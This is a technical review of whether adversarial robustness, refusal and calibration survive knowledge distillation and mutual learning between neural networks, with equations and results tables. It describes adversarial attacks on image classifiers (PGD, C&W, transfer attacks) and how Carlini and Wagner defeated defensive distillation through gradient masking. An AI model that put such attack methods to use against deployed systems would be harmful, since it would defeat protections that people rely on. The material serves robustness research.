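# Robustness, refusals and calibration when neural networks learn from each other's outputs

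## How networks learn from each other's outputs, and what it would mean for a behaviour to survive

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. It began as a way to compress a large, accurate network by training a smaller one, which needed less computation to run, on its outputs. Later methods do not require the teacher to be larger, fully trained, or even a different network. Two networks can start untrained and learn from each other's outputs as both improve, and a language model can act as its own teacher if one copy reads a worked solution that the other does not see.

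Researchers usually judge these methods by task accuracy, which does not measure some properties that matter for safety, such as resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered, refusal of harmful requests, and confidence that matches accuracy. The evidence on whether these properties survive this training is uneven. Experiments on true peers, networks that train at the same time and learn from each other, mainly use image classifiers. Most experiments on language models pair a student with a fixed teacher or with a copy of itself, so any conclusion about peers is an inference.

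### Soft outputs and the distillation loss

An image classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class it can recognise. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$ that add up to one:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The full list of probabilities is the network's soft output, as opposed to its single top answer. A language model produces such a list at every position in a text, with an entry for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The temperature, $T$, is normally 1, and higher values bring the probabilities closer together. Logits of 6, 3 and 1 for "cat", "dog" and "lorry" give probabilities of 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006 at a temperature of 1, and of 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16 at a temperature of 4.

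Much of what a student can learn sits in the small entries. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the case of a handwritten 2 to which a network assigns a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 the figures are the other way round. The label "2" is the same for both images, and only the soft outputs record which digit each one resembles. Numbers that small barely affect training at a temperature of 1, so Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature of both networks during distillation and set the student back to 1 afterwards. Their loss has two parts:

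$$L = \alpha\, H(y, q^{(1)}) + (1-\alpha)\, T^2\, H(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)})$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $p$ is the teacher's soft output and $q$ is the student's, with the temperature in the superscript. $H$ is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student gives less probability to the classes that have high probability in the target. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients of the soft part, which shrink as $1/T^2$. A fairly low weight $\alpha$ on the label generally worked best. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors without distillation and 74 when it also matched the soft outputs of a large network at a temperature of 20. The large network made 67.

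### The mutual learning loss

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Mutual Learning*, did away with the finished teacher. Two untrained networks see the same batch of images, and each has its own loss:

$$L_1 = H(y, p_1) + D_{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p_1), \qquad L_2 = H(y, p_2) + D_{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities lies from another and equals zero when they agree:

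$$D_{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p_1) = \sum_m p_2^m \log \frac{p_2^m}{p_1^m}$$

The sum runs over the classes $m$. In each round the algorithm computes both networks' soft outputs, updates network 1, computes the outputs again, and updates network 2. With $K$ networks, each one averages its divergences from the other $K-1$, so that the labels remain the main influence on training.

*Switchable Online Knowledge Distillation* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the gradient of network 1's loss with respect to its logits as $(p_1 - y) + (p_1 - p_2)$. The first term pulls the network's output towards the label, and the second pulls it towards the peer's output. Zhang and colleagues argue that the label term keeps the two networks from drifting into a shared error. This protection covers the classification of the training images, but the loss has no corresponding term for robustness, refusal or calibration.

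On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, a compact network called MobileNet reached 73.65% accuracy when it trained alone, and two MobileNets that trained together reached 76.21% and 76.10%. This showed that two weak networks could improve each other without a strong teacher. Zhang and colleagues trace the gain to the probabilities that the networks give to classes other than their top choice. Networks with different starting weights soon agree on the label of a training image but still differ on the next most likely classes, and matching a peer spreads probability over more of these. For another small network, ResNet-32, the entropy of the soft outputs (a measure of how spread out they are) averaged 1.71 over the training images after mutual learning and 0.26 after training alone. Mutual learning therefore changes confidence a lot, but these figures don't show whether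 it brings confidence closer to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also tested "robustness" by adding random noise to the network's weights. They left the images unchanged, so the test doesn't measure resistance to attack.

### What stays fixed and what moves

When peer networks train together, each learns to match the other's current output, which changes during training. Only the data and labels stay fixed. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) calls the simultaneous training of a model and its teacher codistillation. It finds that a teacher's predictions help even before the teacher has converged, provided the two networks differ enough, for instance in their starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. The distillation term can do harm very early in training, so the method adds it only once training is under way. In *Peer Collaborative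 Learning for Online Knowledge Distillation*, Wu and Gong (2020) make the target change more slowly by having each peer learn from a running average of the other peers' past weights, which is meant to stop the peers from accumulating one another's errors.

Online distillation, the general name for distillation from a network that is still training, also covers pairs of unequal size. The larger network learns faster, and as its soft outputs approach the bare labels, matching them adds nothing to what the labels already provide. Qian and colleagues therefore track the absolute difference between the two networks' soft outputs during training. When the difference exceeds a threshold, their method freezes the larger network while the smaller one keeps learning ("expert mode"). When it falls back below the threshold, both networks train and learn from each other again ("learning mode").

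Companies have used online distillation at scale. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes how Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, learned during pre-training from Llama 4 Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion and was still in training when Maverick came out. Meta describes only Maverick learning from Behemoth, not the reverse. This matters for safety because a student's faults cannot reach a teacher that never trains on the student's outputs, whereas networks that train on each other's outputs can pass faults in either direction.

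In the older of the two forms of self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier network of the same design as the student. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained a network to convergence, then trained a second one, with different random starting weights, on the labels and the first network's soft outputs. They repeated this over several generations, with diminishing returns. Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation*, class all self-distillation as a special kind of online distillation, although in this older form the teacher stays fixed while the student trains, as in conventional distillation.

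The newer form is used with language models, and the teacher and student are the same model given different text. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the student is given a problem and generates an answer. The teacher is given the problem and a reference solution, and only assigns probabilities to each next token in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is a case of on-policy distillation, in which a student learns from token-by-token scores of text it has generated itself.

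Papers differ on whether the teacher in on-policy self-distillation changes during training. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* describes the teacher and student as sharing one set of parameters, while *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes the teacher as a frozen copy of the initial model. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), the teacher may be either the current model or an earlier snapshot. This matters for safety behaviours because a frozen teacher keeps the refusals and confidence that the model started with, while a teacher that shares the student's current weights changes whenever the student does. True peers are rarer among language models. In *Be My Tutor* (2026), peer models exchange written feedback while each learns to match the soft outputs of a copy of itself.

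### Forward and reverse KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two lists matters. Forward KL puts the teacher first and weights errors by the teacher's probabilities. Reverse KL puts the student first and weights errors by the student's. Suppose a teacher gives three possible answers the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and compare two students, using natural logarithms:

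| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 (concentrated) | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 (spread out) | 0.35 | 0.89 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread-out student, because the concentrated student gives almost no probability to an answer to which the teacher gives 0.49. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated student, because the spread-out student puts a third of its probability on an answer to which the teacher gives almost none. *E²-OPSD* (2026) describes forward KL as favouring coverage and reverse KL as favouring concentration.

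In the mutual learning loss the peer comes first in each divergence, so both networks use forward KL. On-policy distillation of language models commonly uses reverse KL. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) writes that loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S} \sum_t D_{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a text that the student $p_S$ has written, $y_{<t}$ the part of it before token $t$, and $p_T$ a frozen teacher. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that the direction of the divergence and the origin of the text are separate choices, even though practice tends to pair reverse KL with the student's text and forward KL with the teacher's.

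*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) varied the divergence and the source of the text independently. Forward KL raised the entropy of the student's outputs and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both sources of text. The source of the text had an effect two to three times smaller. A calibration result from image peers, which learn by forward KL, gives little guidance about a language model that learns by reverse KL, because the two losses push the spread of the probabilities in opposite directions.

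### Measuring the three behaviours

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within a fixed limit. Mansourian and colleagues write the attacker's task as a search for the change $\delta$ that makes the network's loss as large as possible while its size stays below $\epsilon$. For CIFAR images a common limit is 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, which people hardly notice. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker knows the network's weights, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss:

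$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_k + \eta\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(x_k, y)\big)$$

The operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings any pixel whose value has changed too much back within the limit, and $\eta$ is the step size. Ten or twenty repetitions are typical. PGD can find failures but cannot prove that none remain, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. The standard defence is adversarial training, which generates these altered images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly.

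The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a language model declines, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it declines. Neither figure means much without the other, since a model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate. Both also depend on who or what classifies an answer as a refusal. A search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" can wrongly count an answer as a refusal when the model apologises first and then complies.

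Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. The evaluator sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the predictions. If a network makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 80 of them are right, that group has a gap of 0.10. If the group is a tenth of the test set, it adds 0.01 to the total. Because the gaps are absolute, ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A low ECE also doesn't mean that a network is useful. On ten equally common classes, a network that always gives the same answer with 10% confidence has an ECE of zero.

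An image classifier's confidence is the highest probability in its soft output, which distillation acts on directly. A language model can also state its confidence in text, for example by writing "90%" when asked how sure it is. That number may not match the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Distillation affects stated confidence only through the tokens that express it. A method can improve one kind of calibration and damage the other. Damage to the calibration of stated confidence is a particular concern in self-distillation with extra information, because the teacher has read a solution that the student will not have.

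### Three meanings of "survive"

A behaviour can survive training when a network that already had it keeps it. For example, a language model that refuses harmful requests may still refuse them after learning from another model, which can be tested by measuring its refusals before and after training. Survival can also mean transfer, where a network that lacked the behaviour acquires it from one that had it. It can also mean that both networks end up better than they would have been alone. Testing this requires a control in which the same networks are trained separately on the same data for as long.

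Whether a behaviour survived can depend on what the result is compared with. Suppose a classifier with 50% robust accuracy trains with a peer that has none, and both finish at 30%. Compared with where they started, the first network has lost much of its robustness and its peer has gained some. To tell whether training together helped either network, we would also need to know how robust each would have become if trained separately. Peers that start from random weights have no behaviour to keep, so only the comparison with separate training makes sense for them.

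### Inputs outside the exchange

A distillation loss compares outputs only on the inputs that the networks exchange during training, so two networks can agree perfectly on every training image and still disagree on other images. Attacks and harmful requests usually fall outside the exchange. An attacked image lies very close to an ordinary one, but PGD selects it because the network's output changes there. A harmful request may be about a subject entirely different from those in the training text. Mansourian and colleagues note that ordinary distillation "does not inherently guarantee robustness against adversarial attacks". Some training methods do add such inputs to the exchange, as mutual adversarial training does with attacked images.

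*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026), a position paper, criticises how researchers report distillation results. If $m$ is the main score, $S$ the student and $T$ the teacher, a typical paper shows that $m(S) \approx m(T)$ and leaves the reader to assume that the student also kept the teacher's calibration, refusals and robustness. Wang calls this the retention assumption. The inference fails because each of those capabilities has its own "stress distribution", the set of inputs on which it matters, and the test that produces the main score may not include any of those inputs. Wang proposes that each paper briefly state what the student lost and why the loss is acceptable. One case Wang cites is MetaCompress, a testing method for distilled models of program code, which reports performance drops under attack up to 285% greater in students whose ordinary accuracy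 had held up.

The argument establishes that losses can go unnoticed, but not how often they occur. Wang presents the accompanying checklist of 50 distillation papers as representative but does not claim that it is a systematic survey. Wang also concedes that a difference from the teacher can be an improvement, as when the teacher refuses harmless requests and the student does not. When peers learn from each other, neither network is the standard, so a difference between them does not show which one has gone wrong.

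A student can also learn about kinds of input that were missing from the exchange. Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 from the data on which their small network learned from the large one. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly. After they raised one parameter, the student's bias for the class "3", by an amount chosen to give the best results on the test set, it got 98.6% of them right. The teacher's soft outputs on other digits included a probability for "3", and so carried information about what a 3 looks like. Refusal might transfer in a similar way, since a language model's soft outputs on harmless text still include some probability for the words that begin a refusal. An image classifier's soft output has no entry for "this image has been altered", so any robustness that passes through ordinary images has to transfer less directly.

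## Whether soft outputs on ordinary images carry adversarial robustness

Peers that exchange outputs only on unaltered images can pass on robustness only if those outputs carry it. Researchers have tested this with a fixed teacher, which is the easier case because the teacher's outputs don't change and the experimenter knows how robust it is. The first attempt, in 2015, seemed to succeed even though the teacher was not robust, and within a year two other researchers had explained why.

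### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used distillation to protect a network from attack, not to shrink it. Their method, defensive distillation, has four steps:

1. Train a network on the labels at a high temperature $T$.
2. Record its soft outputs on the training images at the same temperature.
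3. Train a second network of the same design on those soft outputs, again at $T$.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

They reasoned that bare labels push a network towards overconfidence, and that soft outputs would produce a smoother function, one whose output changes little when the image changes a little. The derivative of the softmax seemed to support this. If $q_i$ is the probability of class $i$, $z_i$ its logit and $x$ a pixel, then

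$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial x} = \frac{q_i}{T}\Big(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x} - \sum_l q_l \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x}\Big)$$

For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes this derivative smaller, which should hinder an attacker who uses it to choose which pixels to change. The network returns to a temperature of 1 after training, but Papernot and colleagues expected its weights to retain the lower sensitivity. They called this an intuition and left the formal analysis for later.

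Their attack greatly changed up to 112 pixels until the network gave a wrong class that the attacker had chosen. They tried it on 100 images, with nine target classes for each. CIFAR-10, the second dataset, resembles CIFAR-100 but has ten classes.

| Distillation temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
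| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. At a temperature of 100, the gradients became tiny. Their average size was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. At a temperature of 1, the second network also learned from soft outputs, but the attack worked about as well as before, so soft outputs gave hardly any protection without a higher temperature.

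### Why the gradients vanished

The argument from the derivative holds only if the logits stay the same size, but training at a high temperature makes them larger. Carlini and Wagner pointed out in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) that a network trained at a temperature of 100 has its logits divided by 100 before the softmax, so it learns logits about 100 times larger. When they reproduced the method on MNIST, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one.

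At a temperature of 1, these huge logits are no longer scaled down. Suppose a network gives "cat", "dog" and "lorry" the logits 600, 300 and 100. Dividing by a temperature of 100 turns these into 6, 3 and 1, and "dog" has a probability of 0.047. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "dog" is about $10^{-130}$, which the 32-bit arithmetic that Papernot and colleagues used rounds to zero. In the formula above, $q_i$ is then zero for every class but the top one, and for the top class the two terms in the bracket cancel. In this effect, called gradient masking, the gradient disappears but images that fool the network remain as close to the original images as before.

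An attacker can also skip the softmax and compute gradients from the logits, as in Papernot and colleagues' original description of their attack. That version fails for a different reason, which is that it gives equal weight to raising a logit from −100 to −90, which barely changes the output, and lowering the top logit from 10 to 0, which changes it greatly. Larger logits make this problem worse.

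Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack with a small change, dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax and taking the gradient of the result. Dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change which one is largest, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the real one. With this and two minor changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against a network distilled at a temperature of 100, and altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded on 86%. They had adjusted the attack to suit the distilled network, so the difference doesn't show that distillation made the network weaker. Their fuller paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), presented three new attacks, each for a different measure of how much an image has changed, and reported 100% success on both distilled and undistilled networks.

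In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, the inventors Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted the result, writing that attackers could now evade the defence. They also described a second attack, in which the attacker trains an undefended copy of the network, alters images to fool the copy, and uses the same images on the original. Masking the original's gradients doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need them. Their revised method dropped the high temperature and added an output class for suspicious inputs. Its results, which they called preliminary, cover only MNIST. They also have little bearing on whether soft outputs carry robustness, because the method replaced the teacher's soft outputs with a label and a measure of the teacher's uncertainty.

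### A teacher that is robust

Defensive distillation could hardly have transferred robustness, because its teacher had trained only on ordinary images. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) confirmed this in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, using PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. Their ordinary teacher, a ResNet-18 (a mid-sized image classifier), had a robust accuracy of 0.0%. A smaller student distilled from it, a MobileNetV2, also had 0.0%, and so did a second ResNet-18, whose training was plain self-distillation in its older form.

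The next experiment changed only the teacher, to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The students still trained only on unaltered images, and their loss used the teacher's soft outputs without labels. Robust accuracy was 44.46% for the teacher, 40.13% for the ResNet-18 student and 38.21% for the MobileNetV2 student.

Gradient masking by temperature doesn't explain this result, because raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 only moved the MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy from 35.44% to 38.65%. Variety in the training images mattered more. Without the usual random flips and crops, the student reached 32.05%, which suggests that it learns how the teacher behaves around each image by seeing several versions of that image.

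Students of other teachers did much worse. A WideResNet, a network with about four times as many parameters as the ResNet-18, had a robust accuracy of 45.75% after adversarial training, and its MobileNetV2 student had 5.46%. A second WideResNet was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises any difference between a network's outputs on an image and on the attacked version. It had a robust accuracy of 56.61%, and its student had 21.69%. On CIFAR-100, the student of an adversarially trained WideResNet had a robust accuracy of 1.30%, but it also classified only 25.54% of ordinary images correctly, compared with the teacher's 59.9%. It had failed to learn the task, so its low robust accuracy is weak evidence about robustness in particular.

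Goldblum and colleagues therefore proposed adversarially robust distillation (ARD), in which the student sees attacked images during training. With $\alpha$ as the weight on the label, $q$ the student, $p$ the teacher and $D$ the KL divergence, the loss is

$$L = \alpha\, H(y, q(x)) + (1-\alpha)\, T^2\, D\big(q^{(T)}(x+\delta),\, p^{(T)}(x)\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the change that PGD finds to fool the student. The student's output on the attacked image has to match the teacher's output on the original. This raised the student of the TRADES teacher from 21.69% to 50.42%, above the 46.90% that a MobileNetV2 got from adversarial training alone. It also took about 41 hours instead of 5.

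Much of that gain would have come without a robust teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues ran ARD with an ordinary ResNet-18 as the teacher, the student still reached 44.61%. Most of the robustness in ARD comes from training on attacked images, and a robust teacher adds to it. ARD results therefore can't show whether soft outputs on ordinary images carry robustness.

### An apparent contradiction

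Two years later, Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) reported in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* that standard distillation does not preserve robustness. On CIFAR-10, their teacher classified 56.68% of attacked images correctly and its student 5.97%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they limited attacks to 0.003 of the brightness range, less than a tenth of the usual limit for CIFAR. The teacher was right on 59.4% of attacked images and the student on 1.5%, slightly below the 2.0% of a network of the same design trained without a teacher.

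Their remedy was to match input gradients as well as outputs. For a small change $\delta$ to an image,

$$H(y, q(x+\delta)) \approx H(y, q(x)) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x H(y, q(x))$$

Ordinary distillation constrains the student's output at $x$, which fixes the first term on the right, but it does not constrain the gradient in the second term, which determines how quickly an attacker can raise the loss. Shao and colleagues added a penalty on the difference between the two networks' gradients, $\|\nabla_x H(y, q(x)) - \nabla_x H(y, p(x))\|_2$, and called the method KDIGA. They prove that the student is at least as robust as the teacher if it matches the teacher perfectly and both networks are linear around each image.

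Real networks only approximate these conditions. The CIFAR-10 student's robust accuracy rose from 5.97% to 17.81%, still far below its teacher's, and the ImageNet student's rose from 1.5% to 37.5%. The ImageNet student's accuracy was 31.9% under AutoAttack, a tougher set of attacks, so most of its gain did not come from masked gradients.

Goldblum's 38.21% and Shao's 5.97% seem to conflict. Both come from a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-10, attacked with 20 steps of PGD and a limit of 8/255, so data, student and attack can't account for the gap. The teachers differed, which explains part of the gap. Goldblum and colleagues measured 21.69% with a TRADES WideResNet teacher like Shao's, which is still almost 16 points above Shao's result.

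The most likely cause of the rest is the label. Goldblum and colleagues left it out of the loss, while Shao and colleagues gave the label and the teacher a weight of 0.5 each, which they regard as standard. Goldblum and colleagues also tried adding the label back, with their ResNet-18 teacher:

| Experiment | Teacher | Weight on label | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
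| Goldblum and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 0 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Goldblum and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 0.01 | 82.93% | 28.36% |
| Goldblum and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 0.05 | 91.58% | 9.65% |
| Goldblum and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 0.5 | 92.14% | 2.73% |
| Goldblum and colleagues | WideResNet (TRADES) | 0 | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| Shao and colleagues | WideResNet (TRADES) | 0.5 | 92.56% | 5.97% |

A weight of 0.05 on the label was enough to remove three quarters of the student's robustness. Shao's student resembles the students trained with a heavier label weight, with high accuracy on ordinary images and little robustness. This suggests that the label reduced its robustness too. Nobody has tested this by varying only the label weight with the WideResNet teacher, but it is consistent with every row of the table. Shao and colleagues noticed the same trade-off in ARD, where dropping the label raised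 robust accuracy but greatly lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

So the two papers disagree less about the facts than about what counts as standard distillation. Shao's student also kept some robustness. At a perturbation limit of 1/255, it classified 42.74% of attacked images correctly, compared with 7.43% for a MobileNetV2 trained without a teacher.

### What the outputs have to contain

In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) looked for the part of the soft outputs that carries the robustness. They distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18 on unaltered images and tested it with two of the attacks in AutoAttack, which are stronger than ordinary PGD. The teacher's robust accuracy was 41.5% and the student's was 30.4%. This is good independent support for Goldblum's finding.

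The result depended heavily on how long the teacher had trained. A teacher from epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) produced a student with nearly 40% robust accuracy, while a teacher from epoch 200 produced a student with 0%. Although the later teacher was still robust, it had fitted the training images so closely that the gap between its largest logit and the next was about as large on those images as an ordinary network's. The gap stayed small on test images, but a student learns only from the training images.

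With a teacher from epoch 100, students that matched the teacher's logits ended up 25 percentage points more robust than students that matched its probabilities. Seguin and colleagues compare matching logits to raising the temperature. A confident teacher's probabilities for the unlikely classes are all close to zero, but its logits for those classes still differ.

Memorisation by the teacher may explain an odd result in Goldblum's experiments. The student of the adversarially trained WideResNet saw no labels, yet it classified 92.49% of ordinary images correctly, eight points more than its teacher, and kept almost no robustness. Students trained with labels in the loss behave the same way. If the teacher had memorised its training images, its soft outputs on them would have been close to the bare labels, and the student would in effect have trained on labels. Neither paper tests this explanation.

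Seguin and colleagues tested which of the teacher's logits matter by altering them before training students on them. They kept the largest few on each image and shuffled the rest among the remaining classes. With the top three intact, students had almost 80% of the robustness that the full logits gave, and they needed the top seven of ten to come within 1% of it. With only the top one intact, robust accuracy was 13.3%, and even that came from the teacher's mistakes. The teacher had misclassified about a fifth of the training images, and when Seguin and colleagues corrected those answers, robust accuracy fell to 0.1% while accuracy on ordinary images rose to 92.1%.

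They also built a hybrid target that combined the sizes of the robust teacher's logits with the class order of an ordinary network. Students trained on it had a robust accuracy of 0.00%. The information that transfers robustness seems to lie in which wrong classes the robust network gives higher probability for each image, and softer outputs alone don't replace it. Correct labels remove this information, which would explain why a small label weight does damage.

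### Robust teachers since 2025

Recent work on robust distillation mostly trains the student on attacked images, as ARD does. The teacher's confidence matters even then. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with some of the most robust networks available as teachers. All four teachers below are WideResNets, and robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack.

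| Teacher (depth and width) | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Share of attacks on the student that also fool the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 0.199 |
| 70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.677 |
| 28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 0.149 |
| 34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.981 |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. The smallest of the four teachers had the worst student, which counts against an earlier explanation that a small student can't imitate a much larger teacher. Lee and Chung found that the two teachers whose students did poorly were very confident on images altered to fool the student. Those students also overfitted, as their robust accuracy kept rising on the training images but fell on the test images. The more of the correct label Lee and Chung mixed into the 70-16 teacher's outputs, the less stable its students became under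 attack. The clean-image experiments showed the same pattern, but here the student could learn robustness directly.

Lee and Chung think methods that use only ordinary images, including Shao's, need less computation but inherently give up some robustness. Their own method gives more weight to training images on which an attack on the student also fools the teacher, and it improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

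Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, start from one large adversarially trained network and train many smaller networks contained within it. Each smaller network learns from the large one and shares its weights, so training a student can change the teacher. When they picked the smaller networks at random, most were far less accurate and robust than a separately trained ResNet-50 (a larger relative of ResNet-18). To avoid this, they had to bring in smaller networks gradually. The students here also learn from attacked images.

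### Peers without attacked images

None of these papers measured the robust accuracy of networks trained by plain mutual learning, so what follows about them is inference. The closest result is Goldblum's, where an ordinary ResNet-18 was distilled into another and the student had 0.0% robust accuracy. Two peers that start from random weights and see only ordinary images are in a similar position, since neither ever produces robust outputs for the other to learn from, so their robust accuracy against PGD is probably near zero too. Mutual learning does make soft outputs more spread out, but the hybrid targets of Seguin and colleagues were as soft as a robust teacher's and transferred no robustness.

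Mutual learning is a little more likely to transfer robustness if one peer is already robust at the start. But the loss of Zhang and colleagues weights the label and the peer equally, and with equal weights Goldblum's student kept 2.73% and Shao's 5.97%. The label term, meant to stop peers from drifting into a shared error, would also remove most of the robustness that one peer could pass on. Plain mutual learning also matches probabilities at a temperature of 1, and Seguin's students did worse when they matched probabilities than when they matched logits.

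However, Seguin's best teachers were early copies that had not yet memorised the training images. A peer that is still training is in that state for part of the time, so it might pass on more robustness than a finished teacher, at least until it overfits.

Unlike a fixed teacher, a robust peer also learns from its partner. If the partner is an ordinary network, its outputs and the labels both pull the robust peer towards the confident answers that carried no robustness in these experiments. The robust peer could then lose its robustness unless it keeps training on attacked images.

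## Two robust image classifiers trained together

When two peers both train on attacked images, each becomes somewhat robust by itself, and learning from the other might make it more robust. *Mutual Adversarial Training* (Liu, Lau and colleagues, 2021) tested this with pairs of image classifiers, and is the most direct experiment on robustness between peers.

### The loss

Mutual adversarial training combines adversarial training with mutual learning. For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

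1. It uses PGD to alter every image so that it fools network 1, and separately so that it fools network 2. Call the changes $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$.
2. It computes each network's soft outputs on its own attacked images and on the original images.
3. It updates both networks to reduce the sum of two losses:

$$L_1 = (1-\beta)\, C\big(p_1(x+\delta_1), y\big) + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(p_2(x)\,\|\,p_1(x+\delta_1)\big)$$

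$$L_2 = (1-\beta)\, C\big(p_2(x+\delta_2), y\big) + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(p_1(x)\,\|\,p_2(x+\delta_2)\big)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the soft outputs, $y$ is the label and $\beta$ is the weight on the peer. The first term is adversarial training. The second pulls a network's output on its own attacked image towards the peer's output on the original image. Goldblum and colleagues' ARD matches outputs in the same way but uses a fixed teacher, whereas here each network is both teacher and student.

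The peer receives the original image because an attack on one network often fools the other too, and the first network would then learn from the peer's mistake. Tests on CIFAR-10 support this choice. The second network correctly classified about 82% of unaltered images, but only 64% of images that PGD had altered to fool the first.

For the classification loss $C$, Liu and colleagues use

$$C(p, y) = -\log p_y - \log\big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k\big)$$

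This loss comes from MART, a form of adversarial training that concentrates on images the network gets wrong. The first part of the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second part grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. Suppose two networks both give the right class a probability of 0.5. The second part adds 0.69 to the loss of the network that puts the other 0.5 on a single wrong class, but only 0.06 to the loss of the one that spreads it evenly over nine wrong classes.

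The label here is for an attacked image, so learning it teaches robustness, whereas the students that learned from labels on ordinary images lost their robustness.

### What the peers gained

Liu and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks for 120 epochs, using ten PGD steps per image and a perturbation limit of 8/255. They tested the networks with 100-step PGD and with C&W, one of the attacks Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2016. PGD increases the training loss, while C&W is designed to close the gap between the scores of the right class and the highest-scoring wrong class.

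| Dataset | Training | Original images | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training alone | 84.21% | 49.52% | 49.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART alone | 83.07% | 53.47% | 50.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Peer 1 | 81.22% | 57.17% | 51.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | Peer 2 | 81.91% | 56.30% | 51.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training alone | 57.16% | 24.71% | 24.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | MART alone | 54.44% | 31.85% | 27.81% |
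| CIFAR-100 | Peer 1 | 56.06% | 31.99% | 28.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Peer 2 | 55.98% | 32.54% | 28.42% |

Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the peers were seven to eight points more robust than a network that trained alone, and two to three points less accurate on original images. Under the C&W attack, the gain in robustness was about two points. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the smaller gain is the better estimate. Plain adversarial training had the same accuracy under both attacks, but the peers' accuracy differed by over five points, so part of their gain under PGD is probably because their loss is harder for PGD to increase. MART shows a smaller difference between the two attacks, which suggests that the classification loss it shares with the peers is partly responsible.

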